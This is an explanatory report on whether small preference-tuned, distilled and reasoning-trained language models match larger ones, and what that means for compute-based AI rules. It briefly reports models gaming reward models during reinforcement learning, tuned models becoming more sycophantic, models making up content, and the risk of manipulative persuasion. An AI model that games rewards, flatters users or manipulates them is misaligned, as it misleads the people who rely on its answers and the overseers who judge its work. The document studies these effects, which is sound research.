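# Small tuned models that match larger ones, and what they mean for AI rules based on training compute

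## How models are trained, tuned and copied, and why laws count computation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train one by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the program predicts text well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Since 2023, legislators and officials in Europe and the United States have used training compute to decide which models need special scrutiny. They set a threshold, and developers whose models exceed it take on legal duties.

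Researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to tune a model with 1.3 billion internal numbers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred its answers to those of an untuned model more than 100 times larger. If a little tuning can make up for a hundredfold difference in size, a law that counts operations might be counting the wrong thing, depending on what the tuning changed.

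### What training compute measures

The internal numbers are called parameters. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The program reads a stretch of text, computes a probability for every possible next token, and shifts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given one quiz question may reply with another, because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the right name, then continues through senators, executive orders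 and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model of the same size, answers in two sentences. Both models had learned the fact, and the difference in how they presented it came from post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining.

Counting the operations takes one line of arithmetic. To predict a token, the program performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token, the figure that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is

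$$C \approx 6ND$$

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It measures a quantity of work and not a speed, as a car's mileage does. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applied the estimate to a whole family of models, each of which read 300 billion tokens. For the two sizes in the puzzle it gives:

- 1.3 billion parameters: 6 × (1.32 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP
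- 175 billion parameters: 6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the larger model took about 132 times as much computation as training the smaller one. All of the difference comes from the larger model's size, since both were trained on the same amount of text. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 32 times the computation used to train the larger model.

The estimate is rough. The GPT-3 calculation leaves out the network's attention operation, which typically came to less than 10% of the total. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that encode the vocabulary, while later work included them.

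A small model can take a lot of computation to train, because the total depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. The same compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) argued that the budget of Gopher, a large model of the time, would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and outperformed Gopher. Developers now often deliberately go far past Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the total for the largest GPT-3.

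### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model to produce the answers that judges prefer. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes its central idea. A person compares pairs of short stretches of a program's behavior, and the researchers infer from those choices what the person wants. Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three steps.

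The researchers first used supervised training, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors. This training used about 13,000 prompts.

Next they built a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, turns the scores of two answers A and B into the probability that a judge prefers A:

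$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The researchers adjusted the reward model to make the choices people had made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward therefore has no zero point, and it is connected to correctness only through the contractors' judgments. It measures what these particular contractors preferred to the alternatives, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

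The last step was reinforcement learning. The model generated answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to favor higher-scoring answers. The training penalized the model more the further it drifted from its supervised starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on. Tuning the 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days (about 5 × 10^21 FLOP), less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain it.

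Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reinforcement-learning step has an exact mathematical solution. If π is the best possible tuned model, π_ref the model before tuning and β the strength of the drift penalty, then the reward for answer y to prompt x must be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

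The awkward term is Z(x), which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a quantity the researchers can minimize directly, with $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and σ the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

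DPO makes the preferred answer more likely than it was before tuning and the rejected one less likely, and it adjusts the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It does not need a separate reward model or newly generated answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that the match between the two methods depends on an implicit assumption that can fail.

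Lambert describes preference tuning as "largely about style", with a smaller improvement in capabilities. It can also teach unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, going along with whatever the user asserts) more than doubled in a small model from the open OLMo 3 family after the DPO stage.

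### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why this can work better than training on the original data. An ordinary label on a photograph says "BMW" and nothing more. A trained network also gives small probabilities to the wrong answers, and it rates "garbage truck" as far likelier than "carrot". Those ratios carry much of what the network has learned about how things resemble one another. To bring them out, the researchers divide the network's raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

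$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher T flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities become large enough to learn from.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the plain labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, they removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one setting, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

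Developers can distill a language model in two ways. They can train the student on the teacher's written answers, as they would on any other text, which requires only the ability to send the teacher questions. Or they can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which provides more information per token but requires access to those probabilities. A company distilling its own model has that access. Meta, for instance, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI.

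Distillation makes 6ND estimates harder to interpret. Epoch AI counts three amounts of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to generate the student's training data. The formula covers only the first when applied to the student. A student with a low total may therefore depend on a much larger amount of compute that someone else used to train the teacher.

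### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped supervised examples altogether. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule gave credit for a correct final answer, and for code a compiler ran the tests. Some further credit went to answers in the required format. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

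$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring the format credit. Training then makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore reinforces successes that the base model already sometimes reaches, so it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

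During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, although no one had shown it how to do either.

DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this process because models undergoing long reinforcement learning find ways to get high scores without doing the task well. The company later added preference rewards when training its finished product, DeepSeek-R1, to make it more helpful and less harmful. To limit the same problem, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning.

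Of these methods, only fitting a model to judges' choices is strictly preference tuning. Distillation copies a stronger model, and reasoning training rewards correct results regardless of whether judges like the writing. In practice, developers combine these methods. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes distillation on a teacher's probabilities, then DPO on about 18,000 preference pairs, then alternating rounds of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. The methods can also overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a stronger model, judged part of OLMo 3's preference data, so some of its knowledge may have passed to OLMo 3 through the preferences.

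The policy debate often treats these techniques as one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that sets out the case for thresholds, groups fine-tuning and better prompting together as "post-training enhancements". Epoch AI separates the techniques more carefully, but it too presents distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training as parts of one problem for regulators. This matters because people can then use a result about one technique as evidence about another. For example, a finding that people like a tuned model's answers is weak evidence of what a distilled model can do.

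### The reasoning behind compute thresholds

The case for a threshold rests on three premises: models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, more capable models tend to be riskier, and a developer can know how much compute went into a model before releasing it.

The evidence for the first comes from scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. In their fit, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. But prediction error differs from the ability to complete a task, as the law-journal article notes, and abilities can improve suddenly. Smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

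The second premise is a judgment about misuse and accidents. A model that is better at chemistry or programming is more useful to someone planning harm, and a model trained at a new scale may have abilities its developer hasn't noticed. The premise holds best for general-purpose models. The article gives a counterexample in MegaSyn, a specialized drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours after researchers set it to look for toxic ones instead of avoiding them.

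The third premise is practical and may be the strongest. Developers budget their computation before training, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed a threshold. Testers can measure capability only after a model exists, and they have no standard method for doing so. Companies with large compute bills can also afford to comply. The article concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that selects models for closer examination, without determining how dangerous they are.

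Small tuned models mainly challenge the first premise. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Post-training's share has grown since then, and an operation used for reasoning training can add much more capability than one used for further pretraining. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If that is right, a compute threshold can still cover the most advanced models, though it will miss capable models trained with less compute.

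### Being liked and being able

The preference gap between two models is the difference in how often judges prefer their answers. It is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is the difference in how many tasks with checkable results each model completes.

People can prefer a model that does worse on a test, as happened with the models from the opening puzzle. Judges preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the untuned 175-billion-parameter one. Ouyang and colleagues also ran both on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short scene from four options. The small model got 55% right both before and after tuning, while the untuned large model got 78%.

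Tuning reversed the judges' preference but did not narrow the gap of 23 percentage points on this test. One multiple-choice test does not measure capability in general, and the two measurements overlap because judges mark down mistakes they notice. But the risks that thresholds target depend on what a model can do, so a small model that judges prefer weakens the case for counting compute only if it also matches the larger model on the tasks.

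## What human and AI judges preferred

The first clear case of judges preferring a smaller tuned model to a larger one involved a single narrow task and came two years before OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

People who write long posts on Reddit, a discussion site, often add a one- or two-sentence summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used about 123,000 of these posts to train two kinds of model. The supervised models learned to imitate the posters' summaries. The feedback models started the same way, then went through RLHF based on contractors' choices between pairs of summaries.

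Contractors compared each model's summary with the author's own. A feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of its comparisons, while a supervised model ten times larger won 43%.

Both models had trained on the task, so this comparison was fairer than the later one between a tuned model and an untuned one. But the larger model learned to imitate the posts' authors, and even a perfect imitation would win only about half of its comparisons with the originals. Training rewarded the feedback model for doing better than that, and it drew on thousands of hours of contractors' work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality writing for the supervised models, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from learning by comparison and how much from the extra human effort.

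The feedback models learned to write longer summaries, which at 6.7 billion parameters explained about a third of their lead over supervised models of the same size. After a correction for length, contractors still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time to those people had written of their own posts. They also rated the model's summaries higher for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post's main points. So most of the improvement seems to have been real, at least on this task.

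Size still helped after tuning, and the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model clearly beat the 1.3-billion one. But tuning could only improve the summaries up to a point. When the researchers optimized a model too heavily for predicted reward, contractors began to like its summaries less even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

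### Prompts from OpenAI's customers

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Most of their prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models through a web page, and they tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the kinds of task that academic tests usually measure.

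The researchers tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the smallest tuned model to the largest untuned one. They also preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the untuned model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when the untuned model's prompt included a few examples of good answers.

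A well-chosen prompt for the large model cut the tuned model's win rate from 85% to 71%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the prompt closed about half of the preference gap without changing any parameters. It was the best prompt that two of the researchers found after each spent an hour looking. The large model could already do much of what people wanted, but like other base models it often continued a prompt instead of answering it. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts.

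The main weakness of the headline comparison is that only the small model had been tuned, so the result combines the effects of size and tuning. The result holds when the large model gets the helpful prompt, so it can't be explained simply by the large model lacking one. But showing that size had stopped mattering would require comparing two tuned models. The paper's chart of win rates by model size compares every model with the same opponent, a 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised training only, and the tuned models win more often as they get larger. The largest InstructGPT won about 73% of those comparisons.

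Tuning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain the same model. But tuning the largest model took more than twice as much computation as pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that tuning did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that spending on it was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' prompts.

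The preference result held up in two further checks. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred the tuned models at about the same rate. So did judges working with prompts that customers had written for untuned GPT-3. The judges were responding to more than polish. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the untuned ones. These figures pool models of all sizes, so they do not show how much the smallest model improved.

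### Small tuned models on tasks with right answers

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on public tests. The table gives scores out of 100 on four of these tests. Each model saw some worked examples before answering, which gave the untuned models a fair chance to understand the task.

| Test | 1.3B untuned | 1.3B tuned | 175B untuned | 175B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
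| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive (SST) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

Tuning lowered the scores slightly or left them unchanged. The larger model scored roughly 9 to 12 points higher whether both models were tuned or neither was.

The film-review test also shows how tuning can seem to teach a model a new skill. Without worked examples, tuning raised the small model's accuracy from 59% to 81%, but the untuned model reached 84% when it was given examples. The untuned model could already do the task, and tuning taught it to do so without examples.

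TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, is a partial exception. An automatic grader rated 29% of the small tuned model's answers both true and informative, against 25% for the large untuned model. But tuning raised the large model's score to 69%, so it helped the large model far more than the small one. Human graders found the small model slightly less truthful after tuning than before.

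Two other groups tested models of several sizes on tasks where a pleasant answer isn't enough. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. A response counted only if it matched the correct sentence exactly.

| Approximate size | Untuned GPT-3 | Tuned (Instruct) |
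|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The small tuned models almost always failed this task, which a child could do with a pencil. The largest model succeeded more than a third of the time both with and without tuning, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models a harder problem. Each model saw five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "cat" and "cats", and had to write the instruction that connects them. The researchers then gave that instruction to a language model and checked whether it produced the right outputs on new inputs. They tested 24 tasks, from forming plurals to rephrasing sentences formally. Instructions written by people scored 66.4. The largest tuned model scored 43.6, the largest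 untuned one 6.5, and the three smaller tuned models between 3.8 and 8.8.

Here a model needed both size and tuning to score well. When asked for an instruction, the untuned 175-billion-parameter model tended to write things like "The friend's output was:" and stop. Tuning a small model barely helped. This fits a simple account in which tuning brings out abilities that the model already gained in pretraining, and does little when those abilities are missing.

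Both experiments are imperfect tests of the InstructGPT models. They used models from OpenAI's paid interface, and OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes. Scheurer and colleagues relied on outside estimates of size, and Honovich and colleagues say they only assumed that the models were the ones Ouyang and colleagues had described. If the largest tuned model had better pretraining than the small ones, part of its advantage came from something other than size or tuning. That difference would less easily explain why the small models scored near zero.

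Tuning can also make a small model worse. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tuned models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. Without worked examples, tuning lowered small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, but raised it for models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Programming scores likewise fell for small models and rose for large ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), had also found that modest interventions of this kind helped larger models more.

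Bai and colleagues give two reasons for caution. They collected their feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. Their multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Ouyang and colleagues avoided most of the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning, which is why the tuned and untuned scores in the first table are so close. But preventing losses falls far short of closing a capability gap.

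### When the judge is another model

By 2023 researchers had largely replaced the contractors with AI judges, which are faster and much cheaper. In these comparisons a small model again beat a larger one, and the result was stronger because both models had now been tuned.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and train further) with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on about 200,000 conversations generated by an OpenAI model. Then they applied DPO, using GPT-4's scores for four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. No person labeled any of the data, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. They compared the result with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had tuned on a large amount of human feedback.

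On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and the larger model 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the larger model won 92.7% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

By contrast, the larger model beat Zephyr on most tests with checkable answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Zephyr scored 61.4% and the larger model 69.8%. Zephyr also trailed on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 62.0% to 67.3%, but it led on TruthfulQA, 57.4% to 44.9%. On MT-Bench, Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr kept up with commercial models in several categories but was much worse in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked.

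GPT-4 supplied the preferences that Zephyr learned from and later scored Zephyr's answers. A model trained to produce what GPT-4 scores highly should do well when GPT-4 does the scoring, even if other judges would not see the same improvement. Researchers saw a related pattern in models trained to imitate ChatGPT, which human raters liked even though the models' benchmark results did not improve.

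AI judges also reward length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard answers, which gives a win rate of 50% by definition. Although the model's knowledge stayed the same, its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their remedy was to estimate what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions, in which m is the model under test, b the fixed opponent and x the prompt:

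$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta\text{length}/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term measures how good the model is overall, and the last measures how it does on harder or easier prompts. In the middle term, Δlength is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the typical spread of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated every win rate. The range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates narrowed from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

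Correcting for length reversed some upsets. A tuned Mistral model, which wrote nearly twice as much as GPT-4, had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by 34.9% to 23.6%. After the correction, the Mistral model lost by 30.0% to 38.1%. Preference-tuned open-source models dropped the most in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them, deliberately or not, toward longer answers. The corrected ranking also agreed slightly better with human votes.

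AI judges also favor answers for reasons other than length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. This result is stronger than Dubois and colleagues' because it concerns whether the judges track substance at all. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* tested human evaluators with deliberately flawed answers and found that they rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

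### Public rankings

The best-known source of human preferences is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn millions of votes into a single score for each model. Because the prompts keep changing, there is no fixed set of questions to memorize. For several years the industry treated the ranking as the main public measure of progress.

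Small models sometimes did surprisingly well there. In August 2024 the site's organizers asked why GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small and cheap model, ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same sort of correction that Dubois and colleagues had used, extending it to formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading large models, while several large models rose. So a good part of GPT-4o-mini's high ranking came from how it presented its answers.

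In 2025 the organizers extended the correction again to cover emoji and emotional tone, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Scale AI, a data-labeling company, built style control into its rival ranking, *SEAL Showdown* (2025). These corrections share a weakness, because they are based on observed votes rather than experiments that change an answer's style and keep its content fixed. Arena acknowledges that cheerful answers may also be better answers, in which case the correction would remove some real quality. It also leaves in any stylistic advantage that nobody has thought to measure.

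Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) avoided that difficulty with a controlled experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They made three tuned versions of one pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, using the same amount of tuning for each and varying only the share of examples that came from Arena (none, 30% or 70%). An AI judge then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts.

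| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With Arena training, the win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. Pretraining compute, model size and the amount of tuning were the same across versions. MMLU is a single test, and the Arena-trained versions may have improved at something it doesn't measure, but the experiment shows that a developer can make judges prefer a model much more often without measurably increasing its knowledge.

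Developers had a way to use this. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tried 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest score would come out about two standard errors above the true value. Large companies also collected far more data from the site: Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they say so.)

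In April 2025, the public learned that the highly ranked version of Llama 4 was one Meta had customized for human preference. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI.

Small models have continued to rise in the rankings since then. In a 2026 text ranking from Arena, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B is 84th, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (92nd), Gemini 2.5 Pro (95th) and GPT-4.5 (96th), which was OpenAI's largest model at its release in February 2025. Gemma has 31 billion parameters, so by the 6ND estimate its developers would have needed to train it on about 54 trillion tokens of text to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

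Gemma 4 is newer than the models just below it, so the comparison reflects progress in data and training methods as well as size. Ranks also don't measure how far apart two models are. On Arena, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B has 1,305 points and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 1,481. On the usual chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 176-point lead means a win rate of about 73%, so voters would still pick the 8-billion-parameter Granite model more than a quarter of the time.

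### What a win rate can establish

A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judges. In 2022, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write responses as the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred their best model to the writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against concluding that the model could do a professional writer's job. Similarly, if judges prefer a small model's responses to a larger model's, that doesn't show that the small model is as capable.

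Ordinary prompts are the main reason. If two models can both write a decent birthday message, judges have only style to go on, and the smaller model may well win. Suppose that 90% of prompts are of this kind and the small model wins 55% of them. Suppose the other 10% are hard, and it wins only 5% of those. Its overall win rate is

$$0.9 \times 55\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 50\%$$

The two models look equal, although one of them is hopeless at everything difficult. A compute threshold is mostly about the difficult part.

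Judges can also reward only what they notice. A layperson comparing two proofs or two pieces of security software will often miss the error that makes one of them useless. Careful checking catches more of these errors, and when judges run the code or look up the answer, a preference comparison becomes very close to a capability test. Most votes behind public rankings are cast without such checks.

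Win rates are still good evidence of which models people will use. If people like a small model's answers to their everyday prompts as much as a large one's, many of them will switch to it, and a rule that covers only the large model will cover less of what people use. Win rates are also relevant to at least one kind of harm, manipulation, because appealing to people is part of the ability to manipulate them. Stiennon and colleagues warned in 2020 that someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs. A small model that has learned to win people over may be good at this even if it is bad at hard technical tasks.

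## Capability tests of distilled and reasoning-trained small models

In early 2023, several groups trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models had picked up ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

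### Copying ChatGPT's answers

The researchers collected ChatGPT answers that people had already posted, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website. They used up to 150 million tokens of these answers to train base models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Then 71 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that people preferred the imitation model.

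On tests with checkable answers, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The tests were MMLU, short programming tasks and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
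|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time before imitation training, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agree on this 83% of the time. Asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, an imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. The researchers had left programming questions out of the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't check them reliably, but the crowdworkers evidently couldn't always check the other answers either.

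Their explanation, which is consistent with the InstructGPT results, is that light tuning brings out what a model learned in pretraining and adds almost nothing to it. The pretraining text was roughly 1,000 times larger than the imitation data. Such tuning may even do harm, because training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess.

The last row of the table complicates this. Training on a narrow set of factual questions closed more than half of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from format, because the test counts only exact matches and a chatty answer fails even when it contains the right name. Still, the result showed that copying one skill is much easier than copying all of them, and the later successes were mostly of this narrower kind.

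### Copying a model's working

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small and medium-sized models trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The training set had about 800,000 samples. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers had a late version of R1 generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and added material that required no reasoning. For problems that did require reasoning, the samples contained the full reasoning, including checks and changes of approach. The six models were trained to imitate these samples, without reinforcement learning.

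*DeepSeek-R1* compares the students with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts with PhDs, and LiveCodeBench uses programming contest problems. Scores are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

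| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1 student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 student, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but it scored 33.8% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing gives 25%. The smallest student to match GPT-4o on GPQA had 7 billion parameters, and the smallest to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 70 billion.

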